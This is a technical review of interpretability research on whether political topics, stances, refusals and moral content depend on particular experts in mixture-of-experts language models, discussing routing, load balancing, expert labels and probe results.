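# Whether political and value-laden behaviour localizes in the experts of mixture-of-experts language models

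## How experts are chosen, and what it would mean for a value to be located in them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which many layers contain several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so an MoE model of the same size takes less computation to run. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

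Because an MoE model has separable parts, researchers can ask whether political topics, political refusals, moral content and social stereotypes depend on particular experts. The answer would matter to auditors because experts with identifiable functions could make a large model easier to inspect and let them correct it by changing only a few of its parts, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) suggests.

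### From a token to an expert

The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector (7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V3), and passes it through a stack of layers (61 of them in that model). At each position in the text it keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Layers add to this vector and do not overwrite it. An ordinary layer adds to it twice. Attention goes first and brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Kirouane (2026), in *Does the Mixer Matter?*, writes out both steps for a small model. Without the rescaling that precedes each one, they are:

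u = x + Attention(x)

x′ = u + FeedForward(u)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since each component only adds to that vector, one can calculate how much any single component added.

An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with N separate ones, the experts, and a small learned router that scores them. The attention layers are unchanged and process every token, so a study of experts covers only some of the components that could produce a political answer.

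The router reads u and gives each expert i a score sᵢ. In the common version, which Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out, a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and skips the others. Some models then rescale the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, describe this for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Writing gᵢ for the rescaled weight and Eᵢ(u) for the output of expert i, the layer adds this to the residual stream:

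y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u), summed over the k chosen experts

Take a layer with four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight after top-2 selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | not run |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | not run |

The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 2. Designs vary in details such as how they compute the scores. DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax, but it still picks the top k experts and takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

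An expert's contribution depends on the length of its output as well as its router weight. Suppose expert 1 produces a vector of length 1 and expert 2 a vector of length 5. After weighting, the lengths are 0.73 and about 1.3, so expert 2 moves the residual stream further despite its lower weight. Herbst and colleagues similarly note that a selected expert may still output something close to zero, so they measure activity as the router weight times the length of the output.

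An expert's share in producing a feature can be much larger than its router weight. Zhuo and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's output into many narrow features, and worked out how much each of the eight active experts contributed to each feature. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest router weight averaged 0.23, while the largest share in producing a feature averaged 0.51. Counting only which experts are selected misses this difference because it treats all eight alike.

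The router normally reads the residual stream after attention has added context, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is an exception in its first three MoE layers, where a fixed hash function assigns experts from the token's identity alone. Routing counts from those layers can only reflect vocabulary, because the token "border" goes to the same six experts in a speech for open borders and in a speech against them.

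### Shared experts and load balancing

Some designs add a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router chooses. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each MoE layer beside its 256 routed experts, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has none. Because a shared expert is always selected, routing counts would not reveal whether the computation behind a political refusal took place there. A shared expert also has no router score to raise or lower.

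The routed experts have a different complication. Without some correction, a router tends to favour a few experts early in training. Those experts get more updates, improve, and attract still more tokens, while the neglected ones receive too little training signal to become useful, a problem that *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) also describes. Developers also spread experts over many chips, and one overloaded expert holds up all the others. The usual remedy is a penalty during training. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give it as:

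penalty = N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts used equally, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. It rises to 2 if two experts split all the work equally, and approaches 4 if one expert does all of it.

In DeepSeek-V3, an even load means that each routed expert processes 8/256 of the tokens, or about 3.1%. If 0.1% of the training tokens concerned electoral law, an expert reserved for that topic would have about a thirtieth of an even load. Balancing would push the router to send it other material, and once its load was even, about 97% of its tokens would concern something else. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the underlying conflict between the even loads that hardware runs best with and the uneven specialization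 that the model may need.

DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different correction, which adds a bias to each expert's score before selection. After every training step, it slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts are selected; the weights still come from the original scores. In the four-expert example, a bias of 1.5 on expert 3 would raise it above expert 2, but the weights would then be 0.88 for expert 1 and 0.12 for expert 3. So an expert may be selected for a token partly because it had been underloaded, and then contribute very little to the output.

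Load balancing discourages experts from specializing more strongly when developers measure the load over less text. Qiu and colleagues trained some models with the load balanced within each micro-batch of a few text sequences, and others with it balanced across a global batch of hundreds. If a micro-batch contains only computer code, the first method forces the router to spread code over all the experts. The second lets code concentrate in some experts as long as other text fills the rest. With micro-batch balancing, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in their code or mathematics samples, whereas with global balancing, many experts handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) says that Qwen3 uses global balancing and that the bias method of DeepSeek-V3 also leaves experts free to specialize.

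This probably helps a common domain such as code more than it helps electoral law, which would still make up 0.1% of a typical global batch.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that experts can specialize sharply even with perfectly balanced loads, because the load determines how much work each expert does, not what it learns. However, the proof shows only that such an arrangement exists, and training may never reach it.

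An expert can also meet its quota by handling electoral law together with several unrelated topics. Lasy and colleagues expect this, since text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, and unrelated topics interfere less because they seldom occur together. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, find groups of neurons that favour one domain inside experts that handle several. Researchers still dispute how closely experts follow subject matter, but an expert that handles only politics would be surprising.

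### Why studies count experts and not routes

A token's route is the set of experts that process it, and a political topic could have a characteristic route even if none of the experts on it were political. The difficulty is that there are so many possible routes. Choosing 8 experts out of 256 allows about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ sets in a single layer. DeepSeek-V3 limits each token to experts on at most four of eight groups of machines, which reduces the number to about 7 × 10¹³. That is still nearly five times the 14.8 trillion tokens in its pre-training data, so most sets would never have occurred even if every token had used a different one. Across the model's 58 MoE layers, the number of possible routes has more than 800 digits.

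| Model | Routed experts per MoE layer | Picked per token | Shared experts | Even share of tokens per routed expert | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% | 4.4 × 10⁹ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ (before the machine limit) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6% | 4.3 × 10¹² |

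A few thousand political prompts are too few to cover that many combinations of experts. They are enough to estimate reasonably well how often each of the 256 experts in a layer is selected, so researchers count experts individually. These counts will therefore miss an expert that matters only in combination with another.

DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed experts, 256 in each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers, and an expert in one layer has no special relation to the expert with the same number in the next. If a researcher tested each expert for a preference for political text at the usual 5% significance level, about 740 would appear to have one by chance alone.

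### Topic, moral content, stance and response policy

"Political behaviour" covers at least four things, and an expert could be involved in only one of them. Suppose a user asks a model, "Should people who entered the country illegally as children get citizenship?"

A value-laden question about immigration shares its topic with factual questions such as "How many people applied for citizenship last year?" Comparing texts about immigration with texts about cooking finds experts that respond to the topic, or simply to words such as "visa" and "border".

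Moral content is language about right and wrong, including harm, fairness, duty and loyalty. Answers on the same topic can differ in how much of it they contain. One answer about granting citizenship might say that it is cruel to punish children for what their parents did, and another that citizenship would be unfair to those who waited their turn. Both have a lot of moral content, while a third answer, that new citizens would pay more tax, has hardly any.

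Stance is the side an answer takes. The answers about cruelty and tax both favour citizenship, but only the one about cruelty makes a moral argument. The answer about unfairness also makes a moral argument, but it opposes citizenship. To isolate stance, a researcher has to compare answers that match in topic and, as far as possible, in moral vocabulary.

The response policy is whether the model answers, deflects or refuses. The model can answer without taking a stance by laying out the arguments for each side. A deflection might consist only of a remark that immigration is complicated and people disagree about it. A refusal has a topic and a policy but takes no side on citizenship.

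Experiments can easily confuse a question's topic with the model's response to it. If a model refuses political questions and answers cooking questions, the experts that separate the two sets may track politics or refusal, and the counts don't show which. This matters for the experiment on political refusals in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A better experiment would compare political questions that the model refuses with political questions that it answers. Adding dangerous requests that it also refuses would show whether the refusal has anything to do with politics.

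Policy and stance are also easy to confuse after an intervention. Suppose someone alters an expert, and a model that used to refuse the citizenship question now says yes. The alteration has changed the policy, but we don't know whether it has changed the stance, because the refusal hid whatever stance the model would have taken.

Results also depend on the tokens over which experts are counted. The user's question already contains the topic, but stance and policy become visible only in the model's reply. The model may compute them earlier, on the last tokens of the prompt. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree because one counted experts over the prompt and the other over the reply.

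### Three meanings of localization

A behaviour is localized if it depends mainly on a small, identifiable part of the model. Researchers offer three kinds of evidence for this: the router selects an expert more often on the relevant text, a probe (a simple classifier) can read the property from the expert's internal activations, or changing the expert changes the behaviour. Only the third tests dependence, and researchers can find any one of them without the other two.

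A router can select an expert more often for political text even if the expert does nothing specific to politics. For example, political news contains many quotations, so an expert that helps to close quotation marks could run on 20% of the tokens in political news and 5% of those in recipes. This difference would make it look like a political expert even if it did the same thing in both. In that case, its activations while closing quotations would contain no political information, and switching it off would impair the model's punctuation without changing its political behaviour.

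Every selected expert receives the residual stream as its input, and by the middle of the model that vector carries a lot of information about the sentence so far. For example, an expert might adjust verb endings and run equally often on texts for and against immigration. A probe might still tell the two kinds of text apart from the expert's activations, because they retain some information from the input. That information can be readable without the model using it, and later layers can get the same information from the residual stream whether or not this expert runs.

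**Causal effect alone.** An expert may run on nearly every token and add nearly the same vector each time. Its selection rate then doesn't depend on the subject, and a probe can't identify the subject from its output. But later layers may rely on that vector, so that removing it turns refusals, along with everything else the model writes, into gibberish. A causal claim about political refusals therefore requires checking that the model's other abilities survive the removal.

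There is direct evidence from real models that how often a router selects an expert does not reliably predict how much that expert affects the output. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four statistics that engineers use to judge which experts matter, including selection frequency and activation size. They studied five layers in each of three MoE models and sampled 200 token positions for every combination of statistic and layer. At each position they set the output of the highest-ranked active expert to zero, then did the same with the lowest-ranked one, and compared the damage to the model's next-token prediction. The ranking did not reliably predict the damage in any of the 60 combinations.

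Redundancy explains much of this. In the layers they tested among the first ten of OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues could remove seven of the eight active experts and raise the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by no more than about 8%. In the last layer, the same removal lowered it by about 35%. They measured next-token prediction on Wikipedia text, so the result does not show that political refusals are equally robust. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an expert produces political behaviour because the router picks it on political text.

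Experts chosen for their association with a category sometimes do affect the model's output in that category. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports on a model whose router matches tokens to experts by similarity. Blocking one expert associated with time lowered the probability of time-related output by 33.7%, and blocking one associated with geography lowered the probability of geographic output by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect. But an expert can match a category well and still play little part in how the model handles it. Blocking two other experts, matched to numbers and to discourse words, had almost no effect because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts.

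The two experiments also switched experts off in different ways. Engmann and colleagues set an expert's output to zero without replacing the expert. In the four-expert example, doing this to expert 1 leaves only 0.27 times the output of expert 2. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* blocks an expert at the router, which then selects the next-highest-scoring expert instead, so the example layer would run experts 2 and 3 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a refusal disappears under the second method, the cause could be the loss of expert 1, the addition of expert 3 or the larger weight on expert 2.

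## What routing records show about experts and subject matter

Early routing records showed little connection between experts and subjects. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each expert ran on different kinds of text in Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with eight experts per layer and a router that picks two of them for each token. They took the text from The Pile, a large public collection, and examined the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer. The counts were very similar for scientific papers written in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Only the counts for a set of synthetic mathematics problems were slightly different, and the researchers attributed this to the set's narrow and artificial language.

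The form of the text mattered more. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and indentation in code always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share experts. In Wikipedia text, consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert 14.4% of the time in the first layer, 23.6% in the middle layer and 25.3% in the last, compared with 12.5% by chance.

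These counts were unlikely to reveal an expert that specializes in politics. The model runs two of its eight experts on every token, so if the load is even, each expert processes a quarter of all tokens, which is too many for any expert to process only political text. Jiang and colleagues also had no separate sample of political writing.

### Word meanings and a shared core of experts

Later models have many more experts. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested whether routing in such models follows a word's meaning as well as its form. They studied six models, including DeepSeek-R1, which picks 8 of 256 routed experts in each layer. Their first test used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others, as with "carry" in "carry your camping gear"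 and "sound carries well over water". They asked the model to define the word in context, wrote the opening of its reply up to that word, and recorded how many experts the two sentences had in common.

Because a model with few experts will often reuse them by accident, they corrected for chance:

score = (share of experts in common − k/N) / (1 − k/N)

If two sentences share five of DeepSeek-R1's eight experts, the score is (0.625 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031), or about 0.61. A score of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means identical routing.

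In all six models, the score was higher when the word kept its sense. A second test changed the word and kept the rest of the sentence. In "My last show was glorious", "splendid" would keep the meaning and "notable" would change it. In every model, replacements that kept the meaning shared more experts with the original on average. The differences averaged only a few hundredths and were largest in the middle layers. They were clearest in DeepSeek-R1, where a gap of 0.05 amounts to less than half an expert per layer. The prompt also asked for a definition, which depends unusually heavily on the word's sense, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary text.

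On this evidence, the word "party" should go to slightly different experts in a sentence about an election than in one about a birthday, which would help separate political text from other text. But "party" has the same sense in "the party deserves to win" and "the party deserves to lose", and the experiment gives no evidence about whether the word is routed differently in those two sentences.

In January 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They concluded that the router gives most of its weight to one group of experts, which they call the Standing Committee, whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. For each domain, they ranked the experts in a layer by the average weight the router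 gave them. They then took the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains and kept those with the best combinations of a high average rank and a steady rank.

The top experts overlapped heavily between domains. For each pair of domains, Wang and colleagues divided the number of top experts in common by the number of different experts on the two lists. The average in Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.87. With eight experts per list, sharing seven gives 7/9, or 0.78, and sharing all eight gives 1, so two domains typically had seven or eight in common. The lowest value, 0.53, corresponds to five or six shared experts, while two random lists would share half an expert on average. Wang and colleagues also examined what the experts did and concluded that the committee handles logic and sentence structure, while experts outside it hold domain-specific knowledge. If that is right, a political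 expert could exist, but it would receive only a small share of the router's weight.

This result is limited, though, because Wang and colleagues generally recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same cue for an answer, whether the question is about chemistry or political science, and a router tends to pick the same experts when it processes nearly the same token in the same role.

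Their figures for concentration fit this explanation. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all experts get equal weight and approaches 1 if a few get everything. If 8 of 128 experts shared all the weight equally, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/128, or 0.94. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.95 after averaging over all nine domains, so the average over the whole benchmark was about as concentrated as the routing of a single token. The other two models came similarly close to their single-token values. This is hard to reconcile with training that pushes the router to spread ordinary text over all the experts. The Standing Committee probably exists when a model is about to answer an exam question, but it may be much less dominant in the middle of a political argument.

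A political expert would also have been fairly hard to detect using the nine domains, because they group political science with economics, psychology and public relations, law with accounting and marketing, and ethics and religion with history.

### Labelling experts by what they add

All these studies measure routing, not how much each expert adds to the residual stream. Herbst and colleagues instead labelled each expert from the text on which it contributes most, measuring contribution as the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector.

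They took one 32-token snippet from each document in a version of The Pile until they had two million tokens, or about 62,500 snippets. For each expert, they scored every snippet by its highest-scoring token and kept the top 40 snippets. They gave 20 of these to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to write a description of three to twelve words. For the strongest tokens, they also gave it the three words that the expert's output most promoted as the next word, found by converting that output directly into scores for the vocabulary.

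To check the description, they gave a separate scorer, also Gemini, ten new snippets from the same expert and ten from other experts in the layer, and asked which ones fitted the description. They scored the answers with F1, which reaches 1 only if the scorer picks every snippet from the right expert and no others. They tested eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most experts scored above 0.8.

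The labels mostly describe narrow tasks. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, and one in an early layer completes chemical names that end in "-ine" or "-ium". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in small tasks, rather than in broad domains or in processing particular words.

One case from Herbst and colleagues shows why selection counts can miss an expert's topic. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE deals with role-playing games. It runs mainly on common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but after them it promotes words such as "raid", "spell" and "dungeon". Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters and compared the expert's distribution over them with the layer's average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.10 for the words the expert received and 0.42 for the words it promoted.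 A political expert could similarly run on the "of" in "freedom of", and its most frequent input words would then look like those of any English text.

The line between a narrow task and a domain is less clear than their conclusion suggests. Most people would call an expert that completes the vocabulary of role-playing games a domain expert with a small domain. Herbst and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that, in late layers, the scores for promoted words are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. But merging clusters can only hide differences, so a measure like this tends to rise with the number of clusters even if the experts are not especially narrow.

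#### The trigger-target test

An expert's label can fit the text that activates it without describing what the expert does. Herbst and colleagues tested for this in 30 experts, ten from each of three layers of OLMoE. For each expert, Gemini wrote 20 new examples from the label alone, and people checked them. Each example has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should make more likely. One example for an expert that completes idioms was "We need to address the elephant in the room", with the second "the" as the trigger and "room" as the target. Herbst and colleagues then ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target word's score.

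In most cases the expert was among the top eight. On examples written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. So the labels predict when an expert will run, including on text not used in the labelling.

The top-eight criterion is weak, however, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the other 56 contribute nothing. Any expert that runs and raises the target word's score at all is therefore in the top eight. Ranking first is better evidence, but it shows only that the expert raised the word's score more than the other experts in that layer did. Herbst and colleagues did not remove the expert to see whether the model still found the word, and another layer might have supplied it.

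A label can also pass these tests and still mislead about why an expert responds. Expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 score of 0.88, and one of its test sentences is "Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the site". When Herbst and colleagues studied the expert more closely, they found that it responds to fragments of spelling such as "iy", "az" and "awa". One of the snippets it responded to most strongly was boilerplate from GuruFocus, a financial website. An auditor who relied on the label might think the expert specializes in foreign affairs, or suspect that it contributes to national stereotypes.

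### Dividing a layer's features among its experts

The sparse autoencoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained on a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about a million possible features, of which it keeps the 100 strongest for each token. It detects feature i by multiplying the layer's output by a fixed list of numbers, wᵢ, and adding a constant, bᵢ. The layer's output is itself a weighted sum over experts, so one can split the strength of the feature among them exactly:

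strength of feature i = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(u)) + bᵢ, summed over the chosen experts j

Suppose only two experts run, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs match a feature with strengths of 1 and 6. They contribute 0.7 and 1.8, so the expert with the lower weight produces 72% of the feature. Zhuo and colleagues leave out negative contributions because a feature that an expert completely suppressed would never appear in their data.

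At layer 30, they ranked the eight active experts by router weight for every token, and by share of the contribution for every active feature, and averaged each rank:

| Rank | Average router weight | Average share of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.074 | 0.005 |

The three experts with the highest router weights get 54% of the total weight, while the three that contribute most to a typical feature produce 81% of it. The expert with the highest weight need not be the largest contributor, and the largest contributor can differ between two features of the same token.

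To find out which features belong to which expert, Zhuo and colleagues then averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted an expert as dominating a feature if it accounted for at least 20% of the total. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each would account for 0.8%. At layer 30, 62.1% of the features had exactly one dominant expert and 13.6% had none. Most pairs of experts had almost no features in common.

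They then sampled up to 2,000 features from each expert. GPT-5.5 described each feature from ten passages in which it was active and from the words that it promoted or suppressed. It labelled every expert from the most frequent words in those descriptions, and finally sorted the 128 labels into groups. There were eleven:

| Domain | Experts |
|---|---|
| Computing | 28 |
| Text form | 21 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 |
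| Applied science | 18 |
| Language | 8 |
| Culture and recreation | 7 |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 |
| Safety and advice | 5 |
| Commerce | 5 |
| Society and law | 5 |
| Time and place | 4 |

The number eleven means little, since the prompt set a range of 6 to 13 groups and suggested about ten. The sizes also depend on the training text, a quarter of which Zhuo and colleagues took from a dataset of step-by-step reasoning that probably contains more mathematics and code than politics. They note that nobody outside Alibaba knows what mixture of text Qwen3 was trained on, so they can only guess that the larger domains had more training data.

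Experts also specialize within a domain. In computing, one expert covers Java and Android, and another covers the front end of websites. In a separate check of four experts, none of them political, Zhuo and colleagues found that 86.7% of the Java expert's sampled features concerned Java, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts.

Some experts have no single subject. Expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", but the router most often sends it the words "the", "and" and "of". Removing the most common function words and favouring words distinctive of the expert still leaves the theme of algorithms barely visible, because many of the expert's features depend on context. One is active only on the "<=" sign in the loop of a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, and a word count would record the sign but not its context.

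This also shows a risk in labelling an expert from its strongest snippets. Herbst and colleagues keep 40 snippets for each expert, fewer than one in a thousand. If an expert like number 72 produced longer outputs on exercise than on algorithms, all 40 might be about exercise. Sampling 2,000 features makes the weaker theme more likely to appear, but it can also miss things, because the autoencoder at layer 30 fails to reproduce 25.1% of the variation in the layer's output.

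### Experts with political, legal or religious labels

Both studies publish their labels, and some of them do concern politics, government, law or religion.

| Study | Model and layer | Expert | Subject of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | OLMoE, 11 | 50 | Political and economic concepts: labour, healthcare, public policy |
| | OLMoE, 7 | 43 | Geopolitical entities, conflict, borders, historical regions |
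| | OLMoE, 7 | 47 | Names and navigation phrases in media, politics and news |
| | OLMoE, 14 | 14 | Government agencies, legal documents, military or space missions |
| | OLMoE, 9 | 19 | Morality, ethics, religion, human consciousness |
| | OLMoE, 7 | 7 | Religious and biblical terms |
| | Qwen3, 4 | 51 | International organizations, geopolitics, biogeography |
| | Qwen3, 4 | 70 | Ethnic, national, religious or ideological identities |
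| | Qwen3, 4 | 113 | Titles and roles in politics, courts or the military |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 | 97 | Political economy and social policy |
| | Qwen3, 30 | 28 | Legal documents and proceedings |
| | Qwen3, 30 | 125 | Legal documents, citations, American history |
| | Qwen3, 30 | 22 | Names of government, military and corporate bodies |
| | Qwen3, 30 | 117 | Government safety and event-handler programming |
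| | Qwen3, 30 | 3 | Christian theology and role-playing games |
| | Qwen3, 30 | 65 | Biblical references, fiction franchises, coordinates in vector graphics |

The best candidates for a politics expert are expert 50 in layer 11 of OLMoE and expert 97 in layer 30 of Qwen3. Their labels cover the substance of policy, while the labels of several other candidates cover only names and titles. Two different methods found such an expert in two different models, which is somewhat reassuring. But an OLMoE expert with an even load processes one token in eight, and policy debate surely makes up much less of general text than that, so expert 50 must also process many tokens that its label doesn't describe.

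Many of the other labels mix subjects that a political scientist would keep separate. GPT-5.5 placed expert 117 in computing despite its government theme, and expert 3's label combines theology with game mechanics. Switching off expert 3 to change how Qwen3 discusses Christianity might also damage the model's knowledge of role-playing games.

A plausible label can also be wrong. Expert 76 in layer 24 of Qwen3 has a label about connecting words in "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions and laws", with an F1 score of only 0.30. Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to explanation and causal reasoning on any topic, and that a few conspicuous examples, such as Socrates and Murphy's Law, had skewed the label. In another failed case, the expert was responding to the verbs that follow words such as "can" or "to", although one of the snippets that activated it most strongly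 was about ideologists of the free market and democracy.

Expert 10 in layer 30 of Qwen3 concerns the response policy. Its label, "refusal constructions and safety request framing", does not mention politics, and its group also contains experts on recipes and household advice. The label suggests that this layer has an expert for the wording of refusals, separate from expert 97, but not that expert 10 decides whether the model refuses.

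### Smaller units than experts, and other possible routes

Because some experts, such as number 72, handle a mix of subjects, the expert may be the wrong unit to study. Zhou and colleagues found groups of neurons that favour a single domain inside experts that handle several, and they argue for looking at neurons instead. If they are right, expert 72 could be handling algorithms and fitness with different neurons, and an auditor who labelled or removed the whole expert would be treating two mechanisms as one.

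Another experiment by Herbst and colleagues also suggests that individual neurons are informative. They trained probes to recognize 58 simple properties of text from a limited number of neurons in twelve models. In MoE models, a single neuron in the best expert was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. The comparison somewhat favours MoE models, because OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose the best from, while the dense OLMo-7B has only 32 layers. The properties were parts of speech, elements of LaTeX and code, and surface features such as capital letters. These are much simpler than political subjects, so we can infer little from the experiment about how cleanly neurons would separate such subjects.

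The two views are partly compatible. The Java expert in Qwen3 seems to be a sensible unit for Java, since nearly nine in ten of its sampled features concern the language. Nobody has published a comparable figure for politics, and one would be worth having for expert 97 before anyone treats that expert as a unit.

A token's route does not necessarily show which experts would process it best. In ordinary training, the router learns from the outputs of the experts that ran. It gets no direct information about whether a skipped expert would have done better, and load balancing may push it away from the best one. Olson and colleagues cite earlier studies in which MoE models with random routing performed about as well as models with the usual learned routing. Those models had adapted to random routing during training, so the results do not show that any route would work in a finished model. They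 do show that a model can perform well without matching experts to subjects. If the router sends a sentence about taxation to expert 97, other experts might have handled it equally well.

### What a politics expert would show

If further tests confirmed the label of expert 97, and most of its features did concern economic and social policy, this would be good evidence about topic. It would mean that Qwen3 distinguishes policy from, say, court proceedings by layer 30, and that one expert contributes much of the representation of policy there. An auditor could use the expert as a rough detector of political text, but we wouldn't know whether the model depends on it until someone removed it.

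A link between experts and subject matter would not be evidence about stance, because both studies ran the models on existing text. When a model processes a newspaper column against immigration, the opinion is the columnist's. The model takes a stance only when it writes its own answer, and neither study compared answers that take different sides.

The labelling methods would also tend to hide any difference in stance. Herbst and colleagues ask what 20 snippets have in common, so if ten favour a higher minimum wage and ten oppose it, the answer is the minimum wage. Zhuo and colleagues label an expert from the separate words in the descriptions of its features. "Support for rent control" and "opposition to rent control" would both count towards "rent" and "control", so the label would be about housing policy.

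Selection and contribution size also don't show the direction of an expert's effect. For example, expert 97 might run on every answer about rent control, adding a vector v to the residual stream when the answer favours the policy and −v when it opposes it. Routing frequency, router weight and the length of the expert's output vector would be identical in the two cases, even though this is the behaviour an auditor of political bias wants to find.

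To test whether an expert influences which side of a policy the model takes, researchers would have to collect the model's own answers for and against the same policy, match them as closely as possible in vocabulary and moral language, and compare the direction of the expert's output between the two sides. They would then have to change that output and see whether the model's answers switched sides.

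## Reading moral content from individual experts

Probes offer another way to look for specialized experts. Orion Reblitz-Richardson, of Distiller Labs, trained a probe on each expert in OLMoE-1B-7B to test whether only some carry moral content, and found that nearly all do. In August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the model has no "moral experts" for an auditor to monitor or remove. That may well be right, but the probe scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

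### The sentences and the scores

The test material was 240 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a sentence with moral content and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. For example, "Offering shelter to someone stranded in a storm, everyone helped" is paired with "Offering directions to someone lost in a new city, everyone helped". There are 40 pairs for each of the six basic concerns to which Moral Foundations Theory traces human moral judgment: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

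OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, and Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on the output of each expert, making 1,024 probes. For each sentence, every expert in a layer received the same input, which was the model's hidden state averaged over all the tokens. A linear probe multiplies each of the 2,048 numbers in the expert's output by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as moral if the total is high enough. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes on 192 pairs of sentences and tested them on the other 48 pairs (96 sentences), where guessing would score 50%.

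| Layer | Average accuracy | Lowest expert | Highest expert | Experts above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 76.0% | 89.6% | 0 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 79.2% | 93.8% | 20 |
| 8 | 90.8% | 86.5% | 97.9% | 36 |
| 12 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 97.9% | 57 |
| 14 | 93.0% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 55 |
| 15 | 91.6% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 49 |

Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 scored above 75%, and the other four scored between 72% and 75%. In layer 14, where accuracy peaked, the probe for the lowest-scoring expert classified 81 of the 96 sentences correctly, and the probe for the highest-scoring expert classified 95 correctly.

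Even that difference may be mostly luck. If every expert in layer 14 had a true accuracy of 93%, their scores on a 96-sentence test would still have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 2.8. The comparison is rough because all the probes were tested on the same sentences, but it gives little reason to think the top scorers are better than the rest.

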